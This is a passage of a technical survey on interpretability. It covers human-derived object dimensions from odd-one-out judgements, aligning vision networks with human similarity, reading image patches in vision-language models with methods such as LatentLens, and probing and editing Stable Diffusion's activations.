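Zheng and colleagues' version of the embedding predicted 63.7% of choices on triplets that at least 20 people had judged. Guessing would give 33.3%. Because people disagree, no model could exceed 67.3%, the accuracy of always predicting the majority's answer. In a harder test, they took 48 objects from different categories and retrained the model without any triplet that contained two of them. The predicted similarities between these objects still had a correlation of 0.90 with the measured ones.

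The researchers later extended the collection to 4.70 million judgements. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* reports that the number of dimensions rose to 66. Some new dimensions came from splitting old ones, such as one that had mixed "plant-related" and "green". Others were narrower, such as "dessert" alongside "food". Accuracy on new triplets stayed at about 64%, but the larger embedding better predicted similarity within a category, for example between two animals.

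The number of dimensions, 66, partly reflects the amount of data, so it isn't a fixed count of the properties that the mind uses, although the researchers estimated that it would level off at about 67.5 with more judgements. The embedding also describes an average across people. When the same people saw a triplet again, they repeated their choice 86% of the time, whereas predictions across people can be right at most about 68% of the time. They may have remembered some of their answers, because the repeats came only 16 to 20 trials later, but much of the disagreement between people probably reflects stable individual differences.

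Each object's vector is also based on only one picture. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* notes that the apple pictured might be red, in which case its vector would be wrong for a green one. To address this, the researchers predicted the 66 values for other pictures from CLIP's representations of them. The dimensions can then be used on new images, but these predicted values depend on what CLIP encodes as well as on human judgement.

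A more basic limit is that SPoSE gives each pair of objects one fixed similarity. The third object affects the predicted choice only through its own similarity to each of the other two. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) notes that the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected such geometric accounts in 1977, because human judgements of similarity change with context and can be asymmetric. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that geometric models work well if they can stretch or shrink their dimensions for each context, but SPoSE does not make this adjustment.

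### Giving the task to neural networks

The method needs only odd-one-out choices, so researchers can apply it to any system that can make them. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected judgements on the THINGS objects from ChatGPT-3.5, which takes text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. They fitted a 66-dimensional embedding to each model's choices. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes the dimensions as highly interpretable, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". The embeddings aligned strongly with the human embedding and with activity in brain areas that respond to faces and places. Xinhua (2025) reports that multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's than those of text-only models.

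The dimensions that Du and colleagues fitted summarise the models' answers, although the paper's title refers to representations. A language model could learn from text which things people group together, and then give human-like answers whatever its internal vectors looked like. The shared count of 66 dimensions is also weak evidence of similarity, because it depends partly on how many judgements go into the fit.

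Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, worked instead from the activations of VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They used 24,102 pictures of the THINGS objects. For each triplet, they took the activations from the layer before the output, computed the three dot products and treated the pair with the largest dot product as the network's choice. They then fitted one embedding to 20 million of these choices and another to the 4.7 million human ones. The fitting method, from *VICE* (2022), is a Bayesian method related to SPoSE that also estimates the uncertainty of each value. It gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

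Many of VGG-16's dimensions resembled human ones, including visual dimensions such as "white", "round" and "transparent" and semantic ones such as "food-related" and "fire-related". Two raters sorted the human and network dimensions into visual, semantic, mixed and unclear, without knowing which came from people. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, while VGG-16 had a much larger share of visual and mixed ones. Four other networks showed the same bias, though it was smaller in CLIP. The raters belonged to the research group and agreed on 82% of dimensions, so the sorting involves some judgement, but a check with text embeddings found a similar pattern.

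The standard inspection methods made the network's dimensions look better than they were. The researchers trained a linear map to predict each dimension from the activations, which let them score any picture. Heatmaps highlighted sensible regions, and pictures generated to score high on a dimension matched its name. Changing an object's colour, shape or background mostly changed the scores as expected.

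The researchers then compared the network's dimensions directly with the human ones. The best-matched pairs had correlations of up to 0.80, but even these diverged on some pictures. The network's "animal" dimension was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. Its "string" dimension included things that weren't string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curvy. Someone who saw only the top-scoring pictures would have little reason to doubt either name. Over all pairs of objects, the similarities computed from the two embeddings had a correlation of 0.55.

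Human-like dimensions also tend to be shared across networks. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (May 2026) describes 162 networks with 50 dimensions each and ranks the dimensions by how consistently they recur in other networks. On average, the networks predicted 42% of human choices using the more widely shared half of the dimensions and 37% using the other half. People also found the shared dimensions easier to interpret. Guessing would give 33%, so both halves still miss much of how people judge similarity.

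### Training networks on human similarity

Bigger networks don't seem to close this gap by themselves. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that size and architecture had essentially no effect on agreement with human similarity judgements, while the training data and objective mattered much more. The networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects.

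Three years later, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, changed the networks themselves. Human judgements are expensive, so the team used the THINGS data to train a "teacher" that could produce more:

1. They fitted VICE to the THINGS judgements to estimate how people's choices would divide among the three pairs of each triplet.
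2. They took a large pretrained vision model and learned a transformation $x' = Wx + b$ of its embeddings that reproduced those probabilities. A penalty kept $W$ close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so that pictures that were already neighbours stayed neighbours.
3. They grouped the ImageNet pictures into 500 clusters using the transformed embeddings, and drew 10 million triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher labelled these triplets, giving a dataset called AligNet.
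4. They fine-tuned other vision models to match the teacher's labels.

The teacher predicted 61.7% of human choices on held-out THINGS triplets, where the ceiling was 66.7%. To test the fine-tuned models, the team collected new human judgements, called Levels, at different degrees of abstraction. Fine-tuning improved accuracy most on triplets from broadly different categories. Before fine-tuning, accuracy on these ranged from 36.1% for an ImageNet classifier, barely better than guessing, to 57.4% for DINOv2. Afterwards it ranged from 65.7% to 68.6%. People agreed with one another only 61.9% of the time, but the models were scored against the majority's answer, which a model can match more often than individuals match each other.

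For fine distinctions within a category, fine-tuning raised most models from 46–58% to 59–63%, still short of the human ceiling of 65.9%. The models' uncertainty also became more human-like. On the broad triplets, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from almost zero to about 0.5.

Before fine-tuning, one of the classifiers placed lizards near some plants and fruits, which look similar in texture, colour or background. A classifier only has to keep its classes apart, so it doesn't have to place lizards closer to fish than to fruit. After fine-tuning, lizards were near other animals.

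This reorganisation also improved the models' performance on tasks unrelated to similarity judgements. When the models learned categories from one labelled picture per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy on a dataset of pets rose 2.7-fold. On ImageNet-A, a set of photos that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that perfect agreement with people may not be desirable, because judgements differ between individuals and cultures and contain many mistakes.

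### The same choice for different reasons

A network can match people's choices without computing them the same way. In the example of the dog, the bear and the pretzel, a network might have no "animal" dimension. Instead, it might have "brown" at strength 1 for all three, as before, and "furry texture" at strength 1.41 for both animals. The dot products are still 3, 1 and 1, so the network pairs the dog with the bear with probability 0.79, as the people in the example do.

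If a brown, furry doormat replaces the pretzel, the dot products for people, who also use "animal", are 3, 2 and 2, and they pair the dog with the bear with probability 0.58. For the network, all three dot products are 3, so each pair has a probability of one third. Unlike the first triplet, this one can distinguish the two accounts. A high score on randomly chosen triplets is therefore weak evidence about how a network arrives at its answers if few of the triplets are like the second one.

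Mahner and colleagues looked for such cases. For 10 million triplets, they removed each dimension in turn and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people's choices, while visual or mixed dimensions mattered most for VGG-16's. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and VGG-16 made the same choice based on very different dimensions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses the same procedure to find the dimension that matters most for each human choice, as a basis for aligning multimodal language models with people.

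Removing a dimension from a fitted embedding shows which dimension the fitted model depends on for a given triplet, but it doesn't intervene on a brain or a network. The experiments with altered pictures show what makes a dimension's score rise or fall in VGG-16, but not whether the classifier uses that dimension to recognise anything.

The same objection applies more strongly to the fine-tuned models, because their training directly rewarded human-like choices. The most useful evidence comes from triplets on which an AligNet model and a baseline model without human alignment disagreed. Human answers correlated strongly with the AligNet model's, and every participant agreed with it more often than with the baseline, which relied more on superficial features of style. This suggests that the AligNet model does not reproduce human choices from surface style alone, but many other computations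 could produce the same answers.

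## Reading image patches inside a language model

SpLiCE and the odd-one-out models each represent a whole picture or object with one vector. Chatbots that answer questions about pictures use many vectors per picture, one for each patch, and a language model processes them alongside the words of the question. Researchers can therefore check which of the language model's word vectors, if any, a patch's vector resembles.

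### How a language model takes in an image

A *vision-language model* usually has three parts. A vision encoder, often CLIP's, turns each image patch into a vector. A small network called the *connector* converts that vector to the length the language model requires. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the text.

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and look up a vector for each one in a table called the input embedding matrix. If $v_1,\dots,v_n$ are the encoder's vectors for the patches and $e_1,\dots,e_m$ are the vectors for the text, the language model receives

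$$[\,\mathrm{proj}(v_1),\dots,\mathrm{proj}(v_n),\,e_1,\dots,e_m\,]$$

where proj is the connector. LLaVA 1.5, a popular open model, has 576 visual tokens. Each position can draw only on earlier ones, so a question that comes after the image can't affect the activations of the patches.

During training, the model learns to predict image captions word by word. Sometimes only the connector's weights change. An early example, *MAPL* (Mañas, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), joined CLIP to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, by training a connector with 3.4 million. This took about four hours on four GPUs. The combined model could caption pictures and answer questions about them, although GPT-J had learned from text alone and its weights stayed fixed. This may work because the connector translates patches into something close to words, or because it finds vectors that lead the language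 model to the right output without resembling any word.

The first checks supported the second explanation. Mañas and colleagues looked up the five input embeddings nearest to the connector's outputs on about 30 images, and the words rarely matched anything in the picture. But when they clustered the outputs, a cluster often represented a visual concept such as animals, food or sports, so the outputs did carry visual information. Their connector also condenses 257 CLIP vectors into 32, so no output belongs to a single patch. This makes a match with a single word less likely.

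Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, assumed that connector outputs mean nothing when decoded through the vocabulary, but found that the patches of LLaVA 1.5 became more readable in later layers. To locate the information about individual objects, they chose images in which the model could name an object, but not when noise covered it. They then replaced some of the visual tokens with an average token and asked the model for a description. Replacing the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576, removed the object from 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Information about an object therefore seems to stay near the object's position in the image, which makes it reasonable to read patches one at a time.

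### Three ways to look up a patch

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that need no training, unlike probes or language models trained to answer questions about activations. Each method compares a patch's activation $h$ with a set of labelled reference vectors and returns the labels of the best matches.

EmbeddingLens uses the input embedding $e_w$ of every token $w$ in the vocabulary:

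$$s_w = \cos(h, e_w)$$

LogitLens uses the other end of the model. After its last layer, a language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the activation with an output vector $u_w$. LogitLens applies this final step to activations from any layer:

$$s_w = u_w \cdot h$$

LatentLens, the new method, compares patches with words in context. The researchers first run a large collection of sentences through the language model and store its activations. With $r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ of the token at position $t$ in sentence $j$, the score is

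$$s_{j,t,\ell} = \cos\bigl(h, r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}\bigr)$$

The best match can come from a different layer than the patch does, and it comes with a sentence as well as a word.

In Krojer and colleagues' main example, a patch showing a building matched "stories" in "building with many stories". The input embedding of "stories" is the same whether the word means floors or tales. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, the first for architecture and the second for narrative, and the patch is at (1, 0). If the input embedding of "stories" is at (0.7, 0.7), its cosine similarity with the patch is 0.71. After the words "building with many", the language model might move "stories" to (0.95, 0.3), which raises the similarity to 0.95. In "bedtime stories", it might move the word to (0.3, 0.95), which lowers the similarity to 0.30.

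LogitLens has a different weakness. It uses the model's output vectors, which serve to predict what comes next, so it can return a plausible continuation instead of what the patch shows. On a patch showing the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while LogitLens returned "es" or "potato".

### The LatentLens experiment

Krojer and colleagues built their reference vectors from 2.99 million short descriptions of image regions in the Visual Genome dataset, such as "the door of a pickup truck". They ran these descriptions through each language model and stored activations from eight layers, keeping at most 20 contexts per token.

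They trained nine models, pairing each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the connector, so the language models couldn't adapt to images. They also tested six released models, including versions of LLaVA, Molmo and Qwen.

GPT-5 evaluated 100 random patches for each model and layer. For each patch, it received the top five words from each method and the picture, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. It sorted related words into three groups: concrete (visible in the box), abstract (a related idea) and global (visible elsewhere in the picture). A patch counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words fell into any group.

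Averaged over all 15 models and the layers tested, 68% of patches were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with LogitLens. In the nine controlled models, LatentLens mostly made 60–85% of patches interpretable at every layer. LogitLens stayed below 25% in early layers but reached 60–80% in late layers of the OLMo models. EmbeddingLens made 34–62% of patches interpretable in the OLMo models, starting at the input, but fewer than 20% in the Qwen2 models. Earlier researchers could therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on which model and method they used.

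Patches from DINOv2, which learned without any text, were about as interpretable as those from CLIP. The similarity to words can't all come from the vision encoder, so the connector must create much of it. Krojer and colleagues looked for the cause by changing how they trained the OLMo–CLIP model:

| Change in training | Interpretable patches | Top-five words shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
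| None | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Linear connector | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model also trained | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Only answering "top" or "bottom" | 38.1% | 0.0 |

A connector made of a single matrix works about as well as a three-layer network, so the relation between the two spaces is simple. But the connector has to be trained on a task that involves describing images. When it was trained only to help tell whether an object was in the top or bottom half of the picture, none of the original matches remained.

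### What counts as interpretable

The model in the last row of the table, trained on "top" and "bottom", still scored 38%, but the words that passed were a few generic ones such as "upper", "background" and "outside". These may be true of many patches but give little information about what any one of them shows. The instructions to GPT-5, the judge, were lenient, since a word could pass by being related to the picture as a whole. Even so, only about 12% of patches passed after 100 steps of caption training, when the connector had barely learned anything.

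To check GPT-5, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases by hand, covering all three methods. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human labels in 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.68 implies chance agreement of about 51% and means that GPT-5's agreement with the human labels was roughly two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. That's good enough to support a gap as large as 68% versus 32%, but not to rank models a few points apart. The human labels came from the researchers, so they don't show whether outsiders would accept the same words.

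GPT-5 judged only the words, without their surrounding sentences, because full sentences led it to find associations where none existed. The researchers checked by hand whether the sentences helped in 50 cases where GPT-5 had accepted the best match. The sentence improved the description in 64% of these cases, made no difference in 28% and was misleading in 8%. These figures don't measure how often a sentence fits a patch in general, because the sample left out patches whose best match had failed.

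A stricter criterion gives much lower numbers. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used the same lookup as EmbeddingLens on patches inside labelled objects, but counted a success only if the lookup returned the object's annotated name. A patch of a dog's ear that matched "fur" and "brown" would therefore fail, although it would pass GPT-5's test. About 2% of the patches passed at the input and about 10% after the seventh layer.

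Fan and colleagues also found that a patch can hold more than one property. They made pictures in which a single object fitted inside one patch, and asked the model what the object was, what colour it was and how many there were. The model recognised only six of the objects, but for five of those it also got the colour and number right. Even a well-chosen word would describe such a patch incompletely.

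The corpus limits the answers, just as a fixed vocabulary limits SpLiCE. Its size matters little. A random 1% of the stored vectors still made 67% of patches interpretable on three of the models, compared with 72% for the full set, and 0.1% made 58% interpretable. But all these samples came from Visual Genome, which describes everyday scenes, so the test doesn't show what would happen with medical scans or diagrams. Nouns made up 45–50% of the matches. Krojer and colleagues note that this may be because Visual Genome's descriptions emphasise objects, and not because of how the model represents images.

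### Hub neighbours

In the released models, LatentLens's averages ranged from 86% for Molmo-7B-D to 33–35% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. With the same kind of judging, the reader in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) scored 40.5 points higher than LatentLens on LLaVA-NeXT-34B and about the same on the other models. This is a reason to doubt that LatentLens's low scores mean patches in some larger models don't resemble words.

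In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues published a correction that traced the low scores to *hubs*, a few text vectors that were the nearest neighbour of most patches, whatever the picture showed. This can happen if, for example, a dog patch is at (10, 1) and a car patch at (10, −1), and the stored text vectors are "dog" at (1, 3), "car" at (1, −3) and "the" at (5, 0). The patches share a large first coordinate unrelated to their content, so the dog patch has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with "the" and only 0.41 with "dog". The car patch is also closest to "the".

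Mean-centring the patches and the text vectors separately, as SpLiCE does with images and words, moves the dog patch to (0, 1) and "dog" to (−1.33, 3). Their similarity is now 0.91, while "the" scores zero. Krojer and colleagues also divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates merely because it varies more:

$$h'_k = \frac{h_k-\mu_k^{\text{image}}}{\sigma_k^{\text{image}}}, \qquad r'_k = \frac{r_k-\mu_k^{\text{text}}}{\sigma_k^{\text{text}}}$$

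They estimated the means and standard deviations on separate inputs. After this rescaling, the two low-scoring models and Qwen2-VL-7B, which had also shown a drop, stayed at roughly 50–80% across all layers. The overall average of 68% doesn't include the rescaling, so it understates how well LatentLens can do.

Other methods of reading patches have a similar problem. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) decoded patches through the output vocabulary with a more elaborate method than LogitLens, and found the same uninformative words near the top for different images. They fixed this by subtracting an average activation over ordinary photographs. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that LogitLens returned commas and articles for patches until the researchers removed a component shared with text, and then returned words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". Krojer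 and colleagues report rescaled scores only for LatentLens, so the scores of the three methods they compared might be closer if all three had a similar correction.

### Patches resemble text from the middle layers

LatentLens stores text vectors from several layers, so it can also show which stage of text processing a patch resembles. In the controlled models, patches at the input were usually closest to text from the middle layers, such as 8 or 16, rather than text near the input. Krojer and colleagues call this the "Mid-Layer Leap" and also found it in all six released models. In the OLMo model with SigLIP, most matches for input-layer patches came from layer 8, and from about that layer on, patches matched text from their own layer. In the Qwen2 model with SigLIP, the best matches came from layer 16 whatever layer the patch was in.

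The proposed explanation is that the vision encoder has already combined information from across the picture, so a patch enters the language model in a state more like that of a word in context. A word itself enters as a fixed vector, without context, and the early layers combine it with the words around it. In the controlled models, patches changed little after entering. Their similarity to their input vectors often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4.

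Hubs could distort this result, because a hub stored from layer 16 would count as a layer-16 match for every patch whose nearest neighbour it was. Fan and colleagues' evidence avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on nearest neighbours. They found that visual tokens are much longer vectors than text tokens, so each layer's contribution changes their direction less. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but one of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees. When the researchers shrank the visual tokens to 1% of their length, the early layers changed them much more, and the model understood images less well.

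When versions of LLaVA 1.5 were trained with patches skipping the first layers, the average benchmark score was 53.3 with patches entering at layer 5 and 51.3 at layer 10, compared with 52.7 for the original. The early layers therefore seem to contribute little to processing patches in this model. Qwen2-VL, whose makers also trained its language model on images, differs somewhat. Its input patches match text from layer 4 and change a great deal as they pass through the network.

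### Whether the model uses what a reader finds

Krojer and colleagues say they haven't studied whether LatentLens's readings affect a model's output. They tried deleting interpretable and uninterpretable patches to see which mattered more for captions, but some language models behaved strangely and the results were too preliminary to publish. The interpretability scores also don't track caption quality. Captions from the DINOv2 models scored 4.3–4.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6–7.1 for the other models, even though the DINOv2 patches were similarly interpretable.

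A vision-language model can also fail to use information that can be read from its image patches. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes such as calling a red traffic light green. For each patch on the object, they used LogitLens to rank the vocabulary and measured the share of competing colours that ranked below the right one. If "red" ranks above nine of ten competitors, the score is 0.9. A simple classifier used the scores from all layers to detect whether the patches contained evidence for the right answer, and a second one tested for evidence of the object itself.

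By this measure, the patches contained the evidence needed to answer correctly in 84.4% of the errors made by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those made by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The classifiers can be wrong, so the researchers also calculated lower bounds, using altered images in which the evidence was harder to see. Suppose the classifiers find no evidence in 16% of errors, and in 70% once the object is blurred. If they also find none at least 70% of the time when the evidence is truly absent, then at most 16/70, or 23%, of the errors can lack evidence. Under that assumption, the lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

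Interventions with other methods show that word-like directions in patches can change a model's answers. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies concept directions learned from text to visual tokens. Replacing "cat" with "dog" changed the description of a cat on a couch to a dog on a couch. Removing "cat" without adding anything changed the description to a person on the couch, so the edit didn't simply delete the animal. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* edits the part of the activations that its reading method uses, and made a model describe an ant as an iPod. Huang and Wang could redirect answers to questions that need several steps of reasoning.

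None of these experiments used LatentLens's matches. A direct test would move a patch's activation away from one stored text vector and towards another, then check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. For example, it could move the activation from the vector for "stories" in a description of a building to the vector for "leaves" in a description of a tree. Krojer and colleagues expect that such changes would often alter the answer, but nobody has yet run the experiment rigorously.

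## Depth and objects found in Stable Diffusion before they can be seen

An image generator builds a picture over many denoising steps, and the simplest way to inspect it is to save the picture at each step and look at it. *EvolvED* (2024), first called *Tree of Diffusion Life*, uses this approach to map many generations at once. In one example, Prasad, van Gorp and colleagues ran the generator GLIDE 1,000 times with prompts from ten ImageNet classes, saved the noisy image at every tenth step, and used an ImageNet classifier to turn each saved image into an embedding.

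They then placed the embeddings on a plane with an extended version of t-SNE, a method that keeps similar items close together. One term of its loss pulls similar images together, another groups images from the same step, and a third keeps the images from one run in line. In the radial layout, every run starts at the innermost ring and branches outwards. Images of airplanes start out mixed with birds if the airplane is flying and with cars if it is on the ground, and only separate in the last few steps.

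Such a map can't show when GLIDE's activations begin to distinguish planes from birds. The classifier isn't part of GLIDE, and noise can keep it from recognizing a plane regardless of what GLIDE's activations contain. The predicted clean image is less noisy but blurry at early steps. Researchers have to read the denoiser's activations to find out what it has already computed.

### Linear probes for depth and the main object

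In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) investigated whether Stable Diffusion 1.4's activations represent how far away each part of a scene is, even though the model was trained on flat images without depth information. They also investigated whether the activations represent which pixels belong to the *salient object*, the thing that stands out from the background. The study is small and the model is now old, but it is a natural starting point because it combines probes, controls and an intervention.

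The researchers generated 1,000 pictures, each in 15 steps. They labelled the finished pictures with two existing models, using MiDaS to estimate depth and TRACER to outline the salient object. After removing pictures that were offensive, distorted or unsuitable for labelling, they had 246 for training and 371 for testing.

The probes read the denoiser's self-attention layers, in which each position in the image draws on all the others. If $a$ is the activation of one such layer at one step, with $c$ numbers at each position, the prediction is

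$$\hat d = \mathrm{Upsample}(W a)$$

The probe applies the same matrix $W$ at every position, then upsamples the result to the size of the picture. $W$ turns the $c$ numbers at each position into one number for depth, or into two scores for the salient object, one for object and one for background. In a layer with 1,280 numbers per position, the object probe has only 2,560 weights. The researchers trained a separate probe for each of the 16 layers at each of the 15 steps.

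They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If the predicted and true outlines each cover 100 pixels and share 85, the coefficient is 0.85. They scored depth with the root mean squared error.

| Source of activations | Step | Object (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (error, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
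| Denoiser | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Image autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Image autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Untrained denoiser (best result) | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The probe's accuracy rose steeply over the first five steps and then levelled off. In one example, the probe outlined the object at the second step, when the decoded picture still looked like noise. TRACER couldn't find the object in such noisy pictures. In another example, MiDaS failed on a hotel room until step 11, although the probe had recovered the room's layout by step 5.

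If a sampler adds no fresh noise, the prompt and the starting noise determine the finished picture, so the information about its layout exists from the beginning. Over the first few steps, the denoiser converts this information into a form that the probe can read with a weighted sum. The image autoencoder, which translates between pixels and the latent image, gives some idea of how hard this is. Its activations for the same latent images were nearly useless to a probe at step 5, though it was never trained to handle noise. In later work, Tinaz and colleagues used SAEs to predict the composition before the first step was complete, and other researchers trained a language model to answer questions about early activations.

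### Moving the object

To test whether the denoiser uses this information, Chen and colleagues tried to move the object without changing the prompt or the starting noise. They shifted its outline 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in a random direction. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output showed the object at the new position, then continued generation from the altered activations. They did this in the self-attention layers of the up blocks during the first five steps, with five different shifts for each test picture.

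The salient object in the new pictures overlapped the shifted outline with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69. The original pictures already had a median of 0.46, because the shifted outline still partly covered the object's old position. A similar intervention on depth during the first three steps reduced the median error relative to the shifted depth map from 1.02 to 0.63.

Interventions later in generation couldn't effectively move the object, although the probes could still decode its position. Extending the changes beyond step 5 also made almost no difference, so for this intervention, the object's position was set early.

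### What the controls rule out

The standard objection to probes, that they may learn the property themselves, applies here too. Chen and colleagues tested for this by keeping the labels and replacing the network with an untrained one, whereas a control task keeps the activations and makes the labels meaningless. Random weights still mix the input in thousands of ways, so a probe that could work out an object's outline from any such mixture should succeed on the untrained network too. The probe scored at most 0.30 there, even at the last step, when the latent image is clean.

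Neither control rules out that the probe infers depth from something else the trained network represents. Suppose the activations don't encode depth, but store "sky" along (1, 0) and "floor" along (0, 1). Sky is usually far away and floor is usually near, so a probe with weights (−1, 1) gives −1 for sky and 1 for floor, and predicts nearness well. An intervention would also seem to confirm that the activations encode depth, because adding (−1, 1) to the activation at a sky position gives (0, 1), which turns the sky into floor and changes the depth map as predicted.

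Chen and colleagues ran a finer experiment whose result is harder to explain in this way. They inserted a second copy of an object's depth map beside the first and increased its distance in stages. A second object appeared in the picture and moved farther from the viewer as the distance increased, sometimes becoming blurred like a distant background. This suggests that the model represents degrees of depth, but the researchers had to edit each depth map by hand and give no overall success rate.

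The main intervention lacks a comparison with a random change of equal size. This matters less than usual because a random change would be unlikely to put the object at the chosen position. A more serious weakness is that the training labels and the evaluation both relied on TRACER and MiDaS, so the experiment can't detect errors that these models make consistently.

### Directions in the bottleneck

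Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, searched directly for changes to the activations that would have a desired effect on the picture. They used U-Nets that work on pixels, trained on faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms or painted portraits. They changed the activations in the *bottleneck*, or "h-space" as they call it, which is the middle block with the coarsest grid. In their diagram of a U-Net that produces 256 × 256 images, the bottleneck has an 8 × 8 grid with 512 numbers at each position.

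The method has to deal with a cancellation in the sampler. Without fresh noise, DDIM computes the next noisy image from the predicted clean image $\hat x_0$ and the noise estimate $\hat\epsilon$:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{\text{next}}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{\text{next}}}\,\hat\epsilon$$

Because $\hat x_0$ depends on $\hat\epsilon$, a change in the noise estimate affects the two terms in opposite directions. Suppose $\bar\alpha$ goes from 0.50 to 0.52 in one step. Adding $\delta$ to the noise estimate changes the first term by −0.72$\delta$ and the second by +0.69$\delta$, for a net change of only −0.03$\delta$. Kwon and colleagues therefore use the altered estimate in the first term and the original estimate in the second, which requires running the network twice per step. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023)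 later reported that adjusting the size of the change gives very similar edits without this method.

To find the change $\Delta h$ that makes a face smile, they use CLIP. Let $\Delta T$ be the difference between the embeddings of "smiling face" and "face", and $\Delta I$ the difference between the embeddings of the predicted clean image with and without the change. Training minimises

$$\lambda_1\bigl[1-\cos(\Delta I,\Delta T)\bigr] + \lambda_2\,\bigl|\hat x_0^{\text{edit}}-\hat x_0\bigr|$$

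The first term rewards changes that move the image's CLIP embedding in the direction from "face" to "smiling face", and the second penalises unnecessary changes to the picture. A small extra network learns to produce $\Delta h$ for each image and step, while the diffusion model's weights stay fixed. Training used 1,000 images and took about 20 minutes on three GPUs.

This gives a different $\Delta h$ for every image and step, but averaging over 20 images gave almost the same edits, and so did averaging over the steps as well, which leaves a single direction for "smiling". This direction can stay the same across steps even if bottleneck activations are noisy and highly dependent on the step, as *SCALEX* (2025) describes them. For example, suppose a face has the activation (5, 0) early in generation and (−3, 0) later, and the same face smiling has (5, 1) and (−3, 1). The activations change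 between the two steps, but the difference between the smiling face and the original is (0, 1) at both. The direction may be consistent because the same weights process the bottleneck at every step. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) similarly reports that, in a latent diffusion model, clusters for different artists stayed separate in the bottleneck at all four noise levels tested.

The consistency has limits. The directions for individual steps drifted away from the average as generation went on, and a single direction worked less well for changes far from the training images, such as turning a person into a Neanderthal. The effect of an edit can also depend on its timing. In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), bottleneck-based edits changed coarse traits when made at the very start of generation and fine traits when made 40% of the way through.

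Kwon and colleagues used the directions to make people look younger or angry, make dogs smile, and turn churches into temples and factories. Enlarging a direction strengthened the edit, reversing it had the opposite effect, and adding two directions combined their effects. In a study, 80 participants compared the edited faces with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model. They preferred the faces edited with directions in 95% of comparisons for ordinary attributes such as smiling, and in 63% for styles and identities outside the training data. The edits rarely affected the overall style of a picture or the objects around the main one.

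Random changes in the bottleneck as large as the one for smiling produced realistic faces with only small differences, so the smile depends on the direction of the change and not just its size. But the search looks for any change that meets the CLIP objective, so it doesn't show that the model uses the same direction when it generates a smile without intervention.

### Coarse and fine information by layer and noise level

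Chen and colleagues tested two properties, and Kwon and colleagues chose each attribute in advance. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) instead used SAEs to survey what different layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 represent. They added various amounts of noise to photographs and passed them through the model with an empty prompt. For each layer and noise level, they averaged the activations across each image and trained an SAE on the averages, keeping 32 features active per image. The photographs came from Oxford-IIIT Pet (cat and dog breeds), FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft models), and two broader collections, Caltech-101 and ImageNet.

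To measure how specific the features were, they computed the standard deviation of the class labels of the ten pictures that activated each feature most strongly, then averaged this over the 1,000 most active features. Lower values mean a feature responds to fewer classes.

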